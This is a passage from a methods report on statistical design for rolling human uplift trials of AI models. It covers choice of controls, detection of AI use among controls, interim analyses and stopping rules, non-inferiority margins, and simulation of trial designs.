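"Internet only" no longer describes a control group clearly enough, because search engines now show AI answers above their results. A team has to decide which tools count as AI. Paskov and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who pointed out that controls always have some technology, and that people stop calling a tool AI once they are used to it. For example, programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants.

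Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control group, which provides the comparison within one trial, from the baseline, which is the reference point for comparing trials over time. People running a rolling trial need to choose both, and the right choices depend on the research question.

| What controls may use | Question the trial answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The internet, with AI tools blocked | How much does this model help someone who has no AI? | Fewer people work this way each year |
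| The tools of a fixed past year | How much has AI added since then? | Nobody can fully recreate that year |
| The best model already public | How much would releasing this model add? | A series of small increases can hide a large total |

The last of these seems to suit a release decision, because an attacker can already use whatever is public, but it can hide risk that builds up over several releases. Suppose 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, and four successive models raise this to 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. Each release adds only five points, so no single decision looks serious, yet by the fourth the success rate has tripled. One of the practitioners called this a "boiling frog" problem. Mowshowitz uses the same image for Anthropic's recent results, and doubts that the company's methods would catch a sudden jump in advance.

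Small increases are also hard to detect. A trial needs about 980 people in each group to detect the increase from 25% to 30% with 80% power at a one-sided threshold of 0.05, but about 47 to detect the full increase from 10% to 30%. A team that compares each model only with its predecessor will usually find no significant difference, whether or not the risk is growing.

Comparing each new model with the tools of a fixed past year avoids this problem. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, according to its April card. Those conditions are hard to recreate. A team could run an open-weight model from 2023 and limit searches to pages from before 2024, but it can't restore the old search rankings or make participants forget what they have since learned about AI. The internet-only group in Anthropic's virology trial worked in 2026, so it could only approximate the 2023 reference point.

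Results collected before chatbots existed allow a comparison with people who can't have used one. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has given the same kind of RNA design problem to 57 skilled people since 2018, and Anthropic compares its models' performance with theirs. Earlier participants also differ from today's in who they are and what software they had, so their results are better as a long-term reference than as the control for a particular model.

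In most rolling trials, the main control group should have internet access with AI tools blocked, since this comes closest to being the same comparison in every round. When the result will inform a release decision, the team should add an arm that uses the best public model with its safeguards in place. If an attacker could download a model with comparable abilities and remove its safeguards, that model is the better comparison.

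The extra arm can also serve as a bridge between rounds. If the team tests a new model in January and its developer then releases it, the same model can be the "best public model" in June, so it appears in both rounds, as the regression requires. Its safeguards have to match across rounds, because a model with its filters off in January and on in June counts as two different arms.

The protocol also needs a workable definition of an AI tool. It could block anything that writes an answer to a user's question, and allow tools that only find, rank or translate existing material. This rule would block chatbots and the AI summaries above search results, but leave ordinary search and scientific databases available. Controls will still come across web pages written with AI. The team can't remove those, but a real attacker without a chatbot would read them too.

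### Detecting AI use among the controls

Contamination occurs when people in the control group use AI despite the rules, and spillover occurs when someone with the model passes its advice to someone without it. Both improve the control group's results, so the trial underestimates uplift. If controls who break the rules gain as much as the model arm, the size of the underestimate is easy to calculate.

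| Share of controls using AI | Measured uplift if the true uplift is 20 points | Extra participants needed for the same power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 11% |
| 10% | 18 | 23% |
| 20% | 16 | 56% |
| 40% | 12 | 178% |

About 5% of Active Site's control group admitted to using AI, which would have had little effect on the measured uplift. But the rate could rise from round to round as AI becomes harder to avoid. If it rose from 5% to 25% between two rounds, a new model exactly as helpful as the last one would appear to give 15 points of uplift instead of 19. Concurrent controls don't solve this problem, because they are the participants whose AI use is rising.

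Keeping the control group from using AI is easier when the task is short. A team can supervise participants in one room for two eight-hour days, using its own laptops and a network that blocks AI sites. When participants spread 16 hours over three or four days, as in Anthropic's virology trials, they can ask a chatbot in the evenings. Anthropic doesn't mention checking for this in its description of those trials. Paskov and colleagues write that longer and more natural studies are more realistic but give participants more opportunities to break the rules.

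Practitioners suggested monitoring the control group's use of AI, restricting their laptops, and designing payments that reward compliance. An amnesty after the trial, which lets participants admit to using AI without penalty, reveals use that device records miss, such as on a personal phone. Device records and the amnesty each find only some of the cases, so the number they find is a minimum.

A marker question could provide an independent estimate. The team includes a minor question to which current models tend to give the same distinctive wrong answer. Suppose 60% of people using AI give that answer, but only 2% of people do so under close supervision without it. If 8% of the control group gives it, about 10% of the group probably used AI:

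(8 − 2) / (60 − 2) ≈ 0.10

With 100 controls, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 20%, so the method can detect a serious problem but not a small one. It also can't show which individuals broke the rules, since some people will make the same mistake unaided. The team has to choose a new question for each round, because newer models may answer the old one correctly.

Removing rule-breakers from the analysis can introduce a different error. If people who are struggling are the most likely to turn to AI, removing them leaves a control group of unusually able people and makes the uplift look smaller. The main analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group. A secondary analysis can divide the measured uplift by the difference between the arms in the share of people who used AI. If everyone in the model arm and 10% of the controls used AI, a measured uplift of 18 points becomes 20. This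 correction assumes that the rule-breakers gained as much from AI as the model arm did, which may not be true if they used a weaker model or used it only briefly.

### A specimen control entry

In the specimen appendix for the invented model Marlow 3, the planned trial has 64 people with the model and 64 controls. Testing the best public model as well would take 256 people in two separate trials of that size. With a shared control group, 187 people would be enough for the same precision.

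| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Groups | 55 people with Marlow 3, 55 with the best public model, 77 controls |
| Assignment | Random, with all three groups working in the same weeks |
| Controls may use | Search results, websites, scientific databases and translation tools |
| Controls may not use | Any tool that writes an answer to a question, including search summaries |
| Best public model | Chosen on the cut-off date by the score on the automated test named in the core; public safeguards on |
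| Main comparison | Marlow 3 against this round's controls |
| Second comparison | Marlow 3 against the best public model |
| Earlier controls | Secondary analysis only, adjusted for the round |
| Grading check | 20 stored reports from the last round, mixed with the new ones |
| Contamination checks | Device records, one marker question and an amnesty after the last session |
| If the checks suggest that over 10% of controls used AI | Report the corrected uplift beside the main result |

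The second comparison has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations. If Marlow 3 is only slightly better than the public model, the trial will probably miss the difference, but it can still show how much each model changes performance compared with using the internet alone.

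## Planning the interim analyses and stopping rules

Once the team has chosen its arms and controls, it has to decide how often to look at the results and what it may do after each look. Each additional look makes it more likely that a large difference will appear by chance. Medical statisticians have rules that control this risk, but most were designed to show that a drug works. A misuse trial may also need to show that a model does not help, which requires a different rule and usually more participants.

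### Why repeated looks mislead

Early results vary widely because they come from few participants. If a team tests for a difference every few weeks and stops as soon as the P value falls below 0.05, it will sometimes stop because of a chance difference that would have faded with more data. In 1969, the statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated how often this happens when there is no real difference.

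| Equally spaced looks, each at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

The risk of a false positive rises by less than five percentage points with each additional look because each look reuses the earlier data. If the team kept testing forever, it would eventually find a statistically significant difference even if no real difference existed.

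These figures are for two-sided tests, which count a difference in either direction, so only about half of the 14% would be false alarms about uplift. Active Site used a one-sided test, which counts only results that favour AI, at the 5% level. Five unadjusted looks would have raised its false-alarm rate to about 13%.

### Boundaries for a fixed number of looks

A group-sequential design schedules its analyses in advance and requires stronger evidence at each one than a single test would, so that the chance of a false positive over the whole trial stays at 5%. At each analysis, the team divides the estimated uplift by its standard error to get a z-score, then compares it with a boundary. A trial with a single two-sided test needs a z-score of 1.96. For three equally spaced analyses, the table shows Stuart Pocock's 1977 boundaries and Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 boundaries, with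 the equivalent P values.

| Share of outcomes known | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.289 (P = 0.022) | 3.471 (P = 0.0005) |
| Two thirds | 2.289 (P = 0.022) | 2.454 (P = 0.014) |
| All | 2.289 (P = 0.022) | 2.004 (P = 0.045) |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look, so a trial can stop early on fairly strong evidence but has to meet a stricter threshold at the end. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is very hard to cross at the first look and close to the ordinary 1.96 at the last. A final P value of 0.03 would be significant under O'Brien–Fleming but not under Pocock.

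To keep the same power as a trial with a single analysis, the maximum sample size must be 15% larger for Pocock and 1.6% larger for O'Brien–Fleming. The next table applies this to a trial that would need 300 people for 90% power with a single analysis. It assumes that the team learns each outcome immediately.

| Number of participants | Single analysis | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
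| Maximum | 300 | 345 | 305 |
| Average if the uplift is as large as planned for | 300 | 216 | 240 |
| Average if there is no uplift | 300 | 338 | 303 |

A trial that uses Pocock's boundary needs fewer participants than one that uses O'Brien–Fleming when the model gives real uplift, but more when the model is harmless. A team that expects most models to give little uplift should therefore prefer O'Brien–Fleming, unless an early warning is worth the extra participants.

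A trial that stops early also tends to exaggerate the effect, because it stops only when the results look extreme. With the O'Brien–Fleming boundary above, the trial can stop at the first look only if the estimated uplift is at least 1.8 times the planned uplift. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends planning in advance to adjust the estimate for this bias, where a method exists. The adjustment matters even more in a rolling trial, because without it a model whose arm stopped early will look more dangerous than an equally helpful model whose arm ran to the end.

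### Spending the risk of error

Those boundaries assume equally spaced looks, which a rolling trial rarely manages because groups vary in size and people drop out. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed a more flexible method called error spending. The team treats its false-positive risk as a budget and decides how much of it may be gone by each stage of the trial. One common choice, for a one-sided budget of 2.5%, resembles the O'Brien–Fleming boundary:

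error spent so far = 2 − 2Φ(2.241/√*t*)

Here *t* is the share of planned outcomes already known, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a number.

| Share of outcomes known, *t* | Total error spent | Spent at this look | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 3.71 |
| Two thirds | 0.0060 | 0.0059 | 2.51 |
| All | 0.0250 | 0.0190 | 1.99 |

The first boundary is the z-score that chance alone would exceed with probability 0.0001. The second is the score that gives a 0.0059 probability, again by chance alone, of passing the first look without stopping and then crossing at the second. Finding it takes a short computer calculation because the two looks share data. The team sets the third boundary to use up the remaining false-positive probability.

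If graders are slow and the first look happens when 40% of the outcomes are in, the formula allows 0.0004 by then and the boundary falls to 3.36. The team then recalculates the later boundaries. It can move a look because of slow recruitment or a committee's schedule, but never because of the results so far.

Interim analyses don't have to be evenly spaced. In PARADIGM-HF, a heart-failure trial that FDA gives as an example, the investigators planned analyses after a third, a half and two thirds of the expected deaths and hospital admissions. They stopped the trial after the third analysis because the new drug's results had crossed the boundary for success.

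All these boundaries rely on the normal approximation, which becomes inaccurate when successes are rare. In a trial with only nine successes, like Active Site's, an interim analysis a third of the way through might include only three. A team with a rare endpoint would need to calculate boundaries from exact probabilities or choose a more common endpoint.

### Predicting the final result

A Bayesian analysis combines the trial data with a prior, a probability distribution for the uplift based on what the team knew beforehand, to give an updated distribution called the posterior. Under the usual criterion for success, described in FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the posterior probability that the effect exceeds *a* must be greater than *c*. A team running a misuse trial might raise the alarm if the probability that the uplift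 exceeds five points is greater than 90%.

A team can also calculate the predictive probability, which is the chance that the trial will end with a significant result if it continues as planned. It averages over all the uplifts that the data so far leave plausible. With a flat prior and a normal approximation, the formula is

predictive probability = Φ((*z* − √*t* × *z*<sub>final</sub>)/√(1 − *t*))

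where *z* is the current z-score and *z*<sub>final</sub> is the score needed at the end. The table applies it to a trial with 80 people in each arm, at a look after 40 in each have finished. Five of the 40 controls have succeeded, and the final test is one-sided at 2.5%.

| Successes with AI, out of 40 | Predictive probability | 95% interval for the uplift so far |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7% | −13 to +18 points |
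| 8 | 25% | −9 to +24 points |
| 12 | 77% | 0 to +35 points |

A drug company might stop a trial for futility, meaning it has little chance of showing a benefit, when the predictive probability falls below 10%. The result in the first row would trigger that rule.

Repeated interim analyses are a problem even with Bayesian methods. Granholm, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials*, warn that more analyses raise the risk of acting on a chance finding and may require stricter thresholds. They recommend simulating the trial many times before it starts, under several assumptions about the true effect, to see how often the rules lead to the wrong decision. They also recommend a burn-in, an opening period during which no adaptations are allowed. PREVAIL II, a trial of an Ebola treatment, planned an analysis after every two patients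 but allowed no action until each group had 12.

The choice of prior can also make early stopping harder. The FDA suggests a sceptical prior, which treats large effects as unlikely, to guard against stopping too soon for success, and an enthusiastic prior to guard against stopping too soon for futility. In a misuse trial, the sceptical prior delays a warning about uplift, while the enthusiastic prior delays reassurance. An evaluator who mainly fears false reassurance should put more effort into justifying the enthusiastic prior.

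Another option in the draft is to set the threshold by weighing the harm of each mistake. Suppose that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as wrongly restricting a harmless one. The team should then restrict the model whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. This threshold is far below the 95% or more that researchers usually want before announcing a discovery, and it depends heavily on a ratio that nobody can measure.

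### Looking at any time

Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one planned analysis. A 95% confidence sequence gives a new interval after every result, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. The team can therefore check the results whenever it likes and stop the trial for any reason.

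The price is a wider interval. In one standard version, the team replaces the usual 1.96 standard errors with

√((1 + *r*)(ln(1 + 1/*r*) + 5.99)), where *r* = 0.12 × *n*<sub>planned</sub>/*n*

At the planned sample size, the interval extends 3.04 standard errors on either side of the estimate, making it 55% wider than an ordinary interval. At a quarter of that size, it extends 3.25 standard errors. To keep 90% power, the trial could need up to about 77% more participants, compared with 15% more for three looks with Pocock's boundary.

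A confidence sequence is too inefficient if the team can schedule its interim analyses. It makes more sense in a continuous trial whose results somebody may need at short notice, for example if a developer brings a release forward.

### What drug regulators recommend

Guidance for drug trials has no authority over AI evaluators, but it shows what experienced reviewers worry about. The FDA's current final guidance is *Adaptive Design Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biologics Guidance for Industry* (2019). A newer draft, the FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. Neither document is legally binding. ICH had not finalized E20 by its June 2026 assembly, where it adopted only one guideline, on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of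 the International Council for Harmonisation*.

The 2019 guidance and the E20 draft largely agree. Before the trial starts, its organisers should write down the number and timing of the interim analyses, the changes that may follow, the rule for making them and the statistical methods. They should also control the overall risk of a false positive. FDA typically expects a one-sided level of 2.5%, half of what Active Site allowed. Only independent people should see how the arms compare during the trial. The E20 draft applies this even when participants know their own treatment, as they do in an uplift trial, because the combined results can still be hidden.

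E20 also asks for a "clear and compelling justification" of any adaptive design, including a comparison with simpler ones. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies and European industry groups objected that this demands more work than a conventional trial. The requirement seems reasonable for uplift trials, because a fixed design is often as fast. Granholm and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that adaptive designs are worthwhile when follow-up lasts less than a quarter of the enrolment period. By that rule, a trial with an eight-week laboratory task would need more than 32 weeks of enrolment to justify an adaptive design.

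Under FDA's 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods, companies should set a success criterion for every decision point. They may depart from the usual 2.5% limit on the false-positive rate if the agency agrees, but they must then give a much stronger defence of their choice of prior.

E20 recommends non-binding futility rules. Investigators can then continue after a discouraging interim result without raising the risk of a false positive, because they have not relaxed the final test's threshold on the assumption that the trial would stop. This works well for drugs, but a misuse trial also needs a rule for what the team may conclude if it stops.

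### When stopping would declare a model safe

Stopping for futility by mistake is worse in a misuse trial than in a drug trial. A drug company gives up on a drug that might have worked, but an evaluator who reports no uplift may clear a dangerous model for release. In the example with six successes against five, the predictive probability of a significant result was only 7%, yet the data were compatible with an uplift of 18 points, which would more than double the controls' success rate.

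To rule out a dangerous uplift, the team needs an upper confidence bound below a margin that it set in advance. Medical researchers use the same logic in non-inferiority trials, which show that a new drug is not worse than an old one by more than a stated amount. If a share *p* of people succeed in both arms, the number needed in each arm for a margin *M*, at a one-sided 2.5% level and 90% power, is approximately

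*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*M*²

The table uses a control success rate of 10%. Its last column shows how the numbers grow if the model does help a little.

| Margin | People per arm if AI adds nothing | People per arm if AI adds three points |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 84 | 148 |
| 10 points | 189 | 436 |
| 5 points | 756 | 5,300 |

Halving the margin quadruples the sample size the trial needs. A true uplift too small to be a concern can still make a tight margin impractical, because it narrows the difference the trial has to detect. If the true uplift is three points and the margin is five, for example, the trial has to distinguish three points from five.

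The decision-makers who will act on the result should set the margin before considering the budget, from an estimate of how many more successful attackers they could tolerate. A margin chosen to fit the budget may be too wide. A 15-point margin, for example, permits a success rate of up to 25%, two and a half times the control rate. With 84 people per arm, a model that doubled the success rate to 20% would still pass about 15% of the time. If the trial they need is too large to run, decision-makers should say that they can't rule out the risk.

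The two kinds of conclusion should also have different boundaries. A false alarm does less harm than false reassurance, so Pocock's boundary, which allows early stopping, is a sensible choice for alarms. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary suits reassurance, which should come late. The next table uses both boundaries in a trial with a 10-point margin and 192 people per arm, assuming that 10% of controls have succeeded at each look.

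| People per arm | Raise the alarm if the AI arm is ahead by at least | Rule out a 10-point uplift if the AI arm is |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 15.4 points | At least 5.7 points behind |
| 128 | 10.2 points | Less than 0.7 points ahead |
| 192 | 8.1 points | Less than 3.4 points ahead |

If the model gives no uplift, this trial will rule out the margin about 90% of the time and raise a false alarm 2.5% of the time. If the model doubles the success rate, the trial has about a 70% chance of raising the alarm and a 2.5% chance of wrongly ruling out the margin. In the remaining cases the result is inconclusive, as it would be if the AI arm finished five points ahead.

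A team may stop an unpromising trial to save money, but it should then report that the trial was inconclusive. The protocol also has to cover the case where a very large trial finds an uplift that is real but smaller than the margin. The developer could reasonably release that model if the team chose the margin before seeing the result.

### What a blinded look could have shown Active Site

Every sample-size calculation above depends on a guess about the control group's success rate. The team can check that guess during the trial by counting successes across all arms together, without finding out who was in which arm. FDA says that planned changes based on such blinded counts have little or no effect on false positives. Its example is a trial of Eliprodil for severe head injury, whose investigators were unsure how many patients in the placebo group would recover. After checking the blinded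 data, they increased the trial from 400 patients to 450.

Active Site's trial shows the harm a wrong guess can do. Hong and colleagues based the trial's size on pilot simulations of each core task. The blinded rates below combine the arms.

| Task | Planned rate, internet only | Planned rate, AI | Planned rate, both arms | Actual rate, both arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 56% | 62% |
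| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 72% | 17% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 53% | 15% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 30% | 6% |

The plan implied that about 45 people would complete all three tasks, or 29 if AI was no help, but only nine did. Cell culture went slightly better than planned, so the error was in the other two tasks.

The team could have noticed during the trial that successes were falling short of the plan. Participants could start cloning early and got their sequencing results within 24 hours, so staff could have counted successes each week across both arms combined. If successes had arrived evenly between the third and eighth weeks, the planned rate would have produced about 55 by the end of week five, and the actual rate 13. The timing is an assumption, but staff would probably have noticed a gap that large.

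By then the team could do little about it, because everyone had started together and there was no time to recruit and train more people. If the laboratory had taken 40 people at a time, the first group's results would have arrived while recruitment was still open. Under the plan's assumptions, about 12 people in that group would have succeeded, or seven or eight if AI made no difference. At the actual rate, two or three would have. If the planned control rate had been right, the chance of two or fewer successes would have been about 1%.

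From a blinded count at the end of the trial, the investigators could also have known that only a very lopsided result would be significant. The AI arm needed at least eight of the nine total successes to reach P < 0.05. Even all nine would have given it a success rate of only 11.7%, far below the 40.4% in the plan.

Suppose the team had then recalculated the sample size. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power, at a two-sided 5% level, it would need about 320 people in each arm:

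*n* = (1.96√(2 × 0.099 × 0.901) + 0.84√(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868))²/0.066² ≈ 320

The earlier estimate of 315 was for a doubling of the odds, which is a slightly smaller effect, tested at a looser threshold. Testing 640 people in a laboratory with 40 places would take 16 groups and about two and a half years. The sensible response would have been to choose an easier task or a different endpoint while everyone was still blinded.

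A re-estimation rule therefore needs a maximum size and an instruction for what to do when the calculation exceeds it. FDA's E20 draft calls for setting the minimum and maximum sizes in advance. It also warns that changing the size after seeing which arm is ahead can more than double the risk of a false positive if the final analysis ignores the change. Anyone who knows the formula could also work backwards from the new size to the interim result, though allowing only two or three possible sizes reveals less.

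In a trial meant to rule out uplift, a blinded rate of 14% could mean that both arms are at 14%, or that the controls are at 10% and the AI arm at 18%, so the team should calculate the sample size for both cases. The team should also simulate its rule for changing the sample size before relying on it. E20 notes that in non-inferiority trials, even a blinded change can raise the error rate of the ordinary test.

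### Partial progress as an early endpoint

Few people finish a hard task, but many complete its first steps, and they do so sooner. Granholm and colleagues allow an earlier or closely related outcome to guide a trial's adaptations, if the designers choose it carefully. Active Site collected two such measures. It registered a milestone for each task in advance and later divided the last four tasks into 22 steps.

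The steps favoured AI almost throughout, with an estimated 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that it helped people get further. The milestones also favoured AI, except in virus production. But the final results favoured AI in virus production and the controls in cloning, so for two of the three core tasks the milestone and the final result favoured opposite groups. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, which is a reason not to stop a trial because of them.

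Hong and colleagues also found that people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the controls, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. An interim analysis based on how quickly people got started would have shown an advantage that soon disappeared.

Early progress can mislead even in a large trial, because AI may help weaker participants pass the first stage but not the next. Suppose 60% of people with AI and 40% of controls pass the first stage, and of those who pass, 20% of the AI users and 30% of the controls finish the task. Then 12% of each arm finishes. With 75 people per arm, a test of the first stage would probably be significant, even though AI made no difference to how many people finished the task. Early results can also hide a difference, as in the Los Alamos pilot, where a gap between the groups appeared only after the first day's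 work.

Partial progress should therefore have a limited role. A large early advantage for AI can justify temporary safeguards while the trial continues, and the team can change the task if the count is low across both arms. The team should never treat an early tie as evidence of safety and end the trial.

A rolling trial can gradually test whether its early endpoint deserves more weight by checking whether models that produce a larger uplift at the first stage also produce a larger uplift at the end. Showing that individuals who start well tend to finish isn't enough, since that would also be true in the example above. Each model contributes only one data point, so a team that tests two models a year would have six after three years.

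## Comparing speed, precision and comparability before launch

The arms, controls and stopping rules of a rolling trial affect one another, so a team should compare complete designs before it recruits anyone. It can do this by simulating each candidate trial thousands of times with invented participants. Because the team sets the true uplift in the simulation, it can measure how often each design reaches the right conclusion and how long that takes.

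### How to simulate a trial

The simulation's inputs are the control group's success rate, the uplift from each model, the size of each arm, the speed of recruitment, the time until outcomes arrive and the release dates. The team should also include the dropouts it expects and some secret AI use by controls. For each simulated participant, the program picks an arm at random, draws a success or failure with the probability set for that arm, and reveals the outcome after the expected delay. It then applies the protocol's written rules and records what the team would have concluded.

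An uplift trial needs at least four scenarios: no uplift, uplift at the margin that decision-makers care about, drift in everyone's success rate, and a new model that appears mid-round. For each one, the team compares the rates of false alarm and false reassurance, the share of inconclusive trials, the typical error in the estimated uplift, and the time to a result. It should look at the worst cases as well as the averages because, as Granholm and colleagues warn, a low average sample size can hide a small chance of a very large trial.

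Their worked example compares three medical treatments in up to 10,000 patients and stops when one has a 99% probability of being the best. In 10,000 simulated trials of equally good treatments, this rule wrongly picked a winner 5.3% of the time. Raising the threshold to 99.04% lowered this to 4.8%. But about a third of the simulated trials still reached no conclusion, which suggests the design needs more patients or a looser rule for declaring the treatments equivalent.

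Granholm and colleagues recommend 100,000 runs for estimating the false-positive rate and say that 10,000 may be enough for other outputs. Their free software, adaptr, can't add arms partway through a trial, so an uplift team would have to write the code for that itself.

The team should then vary the inputs it is least sure of while keeping the stopping rules fixed. A trial with 150 people per arm has about a 79% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%, at a one-sided threshold of 0.05. If the task is harder than expected and the rates are 5% and 10%, that chance falls to 50%, even though AI still doubles the success rate. Active Site's control group succeeded about a third as often as planned, so a cautious team would test a drop in the control group's success rate at least that large.

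### One year, six models and 300 participants

Suppose a developer releases a new model every two months, and a team can test 25 people a month, or 300 a year. The task takes a few days, and grading and analysis take a month after the last session. In the control group 10% succeed, and with any of the six models 20% do. If *m* people have the model and *c* are controls, the 95% margin of error on the uplift is

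1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/*m* + 0.1 × 0.9/*c*)

The table applies this formula to six ways of using the 300 people. The last column assumes that releases continue at the same pace the following year.

| Design | Models covered | Margin of error (points) | Chance of detecting the uplift | Wait from release to result | Newer models out by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial, 150 per arm | 1 | ±8 | 79% | 13 months | 6 |
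| Two trials, 75 per arm | 2 | ±11 | 53% | 7 months | 3 |
| Three rounds, 50 per arm | 3 | ±14 | 41% | 5 months | 2 |
| Six rounds, 25 per arm | 6 | ±20 | 26% | 3 months | 1 |
| Six rounds, the year's controls pooled | 6 | ±16 | 33% | 3 months for the last model; up to 13 for the first | 1 to 6 |
| Two half-year batches, each with 35 people per model and 45 shared controls | 6 | ±16 | 34% | 7 to 11 months | 3 to 5 |

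The single trial is precise, but the model it tests is six releases out of date by the time the result arrives. The six small rounds keep up with the releases, but each can miss a doubling of the success rate about three times in four. This estimate is optimistic, because the normal approximation works poorly with so few successes. With Fisher's exact test, which Active Site used, each round has only about a 16% chance of detecting the doubling. Estimating uplift for all six models to within eight percentage points, each with its own controls, would take 1,800 people.

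Pooling the year's controls increases the control group from 25 to 150 but reduces the margin only from 20 points to 16, because the 25 people with the model now account for 91% of the variance (0.0064 of 0.0070). Even an unlimited number of controls would leave a margin of 15.7 points. Moving people from the control group to the model arms would reduce the margin to about 14.5 points, but each round would then have only 12 controls of its own.

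Pooling also doesn't give the 16-point margin right away. When the first model's result is due, it has only its own 25 controls, so its margin is 20 points until later controls join the analysis. The half-year batches reach 16 points using only concurrent controls, which avoids the problem of drift. They also allow more precise comparisons between models, to within about 19 points for two models in the same batch, against 28 for two models from separate small rounds.

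Averaged over the year, the six small rounds estimate uplift to within eight points, as the single trial does. That average might be enough for a government asking how much current models help novices, but it would not be enough for a developer deciding about one model.

### What the four scenarios show

The next table compares the single trial with a small round in several scenarios. The last column is for the final round of the year, when all 150 controls are available. An alarm is a significant result at a one-sided threshold of 0.05. A trial or round rules out an uplift if the upper end of its 95% interval is below that uplift.

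| Scenario and conclusion | One trial, 150 per arm | One round, 25 per arm | Final round, controls pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uplift: false alarm | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| No uplift: rules out a 10-point uplift | 82% | 22% | 34% |
| Uplift of 10 points: alarm | 79% | 26% | 33% |
| Uplift of 20 points: alarm | Over 99% | 57% | 68% |
| No uplift, but everyone's success rate drifts from 10% to 16% over the year: false alarm | 5% | 5% | 10% |

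Small rounds are particularly bad at showing that a model is harmless. Each would clear a harmless model only about one time in five, so a team that ran six would usually have to report that it couldn't rule out a 10-point uplift.

A model released partway through is easier to add to a single large trial than to a small round. If a second model comes out when the large trial is half finished, the team can divide the remaining 150 people equally among the two models and the control group. The first model's margin rises only from 8.0 to 8.8 points, and the second model's margin is 14 points. Halfway through a 50-person round, the same change would leave about eight people for each group and give the new model a margin of 35 points, so it would be better to wait for the next round.

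Whether the small rounds are good enough depends on the smallest uplift that matters. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that a trial should have 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. From a baseline success rate of 10%, a fivefold increase would bring the rate to 50%, which a round with 25 people per arm would detect about 95% of the time. But the same round would miss a tripling, to 30%, more than 40% of the time, and a model that triples the number of successful attackers also seems concerning.

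Vaccaro and colleagues also propose measuring uplift as a ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. But in a small round, all the controls could fail by chance. If the true success rate without AI is 10% and each round has 25 controls, there is a 7% chance that none succeed in a given round, and a 36% chance that this happens at least once in six rounds. A rolling trial should therefore base its alarms on the difference in success rates and its interval.

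### Borrowing strength from earlier models

Partial pooling is a compromise between analysing each model alone and treating them all as one. Hong and colleagues used it to combine Active Site's five tasks, and a rolling trial could use it to combine successive models. The analysis pulls each model's estimate towards the average of all the models:

pooled estimate = *w* × model's own result + (1 − *w*) × average result

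*w* = τ²/(τ² + *s*²)

Here *s* is the standard error of each model's own result, about 10 points in a round of 25 per arm, and τ is the standard deviation of the true uplifts across models. If models differ little, τ is small and the analysis relies mostly on the average. The method assumes that the models are similar enough for the team to learn something about the sixth from results on the other five.

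That assumption fails when capability jumps. Suppose the first five models each give an uplift of five points and the sixth gives 30. The table shows the average estimate for the sixth model under different assumptions about τ.

| Assumed spread between models, τ | Weight on the model's own result | Margin of error claimed | Estimate for the 30-point model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 20% | ±11 | 13 |
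| 10 points | 50% | ±15 | 20 |
| 20 points | 80% | ±18 | 26 |
| No pooling | 100% | ±20 | 30 |

In the first row, pooling makes six rounds of 25 look as precise as two trials of 75. But the interval for the sixth model runs from about 2 to 25 points and excludes the true value. Stronger pooling adds precision but also hides more of the jump that the team most needs to see. The team could estimate τ from the data, but six imprecise results would give only a rough estimate, and the first five would suggest that models hardly differ.

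It might be better to pull the estimate toward a prediction based on automated tests. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a regression that predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using past trials to set the weights. Developers would then save human trials for spot checks and for models with a high predicted uplift. If the sixth model's benchmark scores had jumped too, the prediction would rise with them.

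Nobody has tested this proposal on uplift trials, and little data is available for it. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine sets of published results, several without sample sizes or numerical outcomes. The tasks also differ. People using Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as controls when planning how to acquire a bioweapon, but 1.82 times as high on a virus reconstruction task. A regression would have to separate the effects of different tasks from those of different models. It would also fail if a model had already reached the benchmarks' maximum scores, or improved in ways the benchmarks don't measure.

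Pooling is still useful for estimating the year's average and for ranking models. If all six models have a true uplift of 10 points and each estimate has a standard error of 10 points, the largest of the six estimates will average about 23 points by chance alone. Pooling corrects most of that exaggeration. The team should use the unpooled result to decide whether to raise an alarm, and should publish both results side by side.

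### Getting more from each participant

A baseline measurement is a test that participants take before randomisation. If their scores correlate at *r* with the outcome, adjusting for them multiplies the margin of error by about √(1 − *r*²). A correlation of 0.3 reduces a 20-point margin to 19, and one of 0.6 reduces it to 16. The adjustment is low-risk because AI can't have affected a test taken beforehand. But the gain will usually be small on a hard pass-or-fail task, because when only 10% of people pass, even a perfect predictor has a correlation of just under 0.6 with passing.

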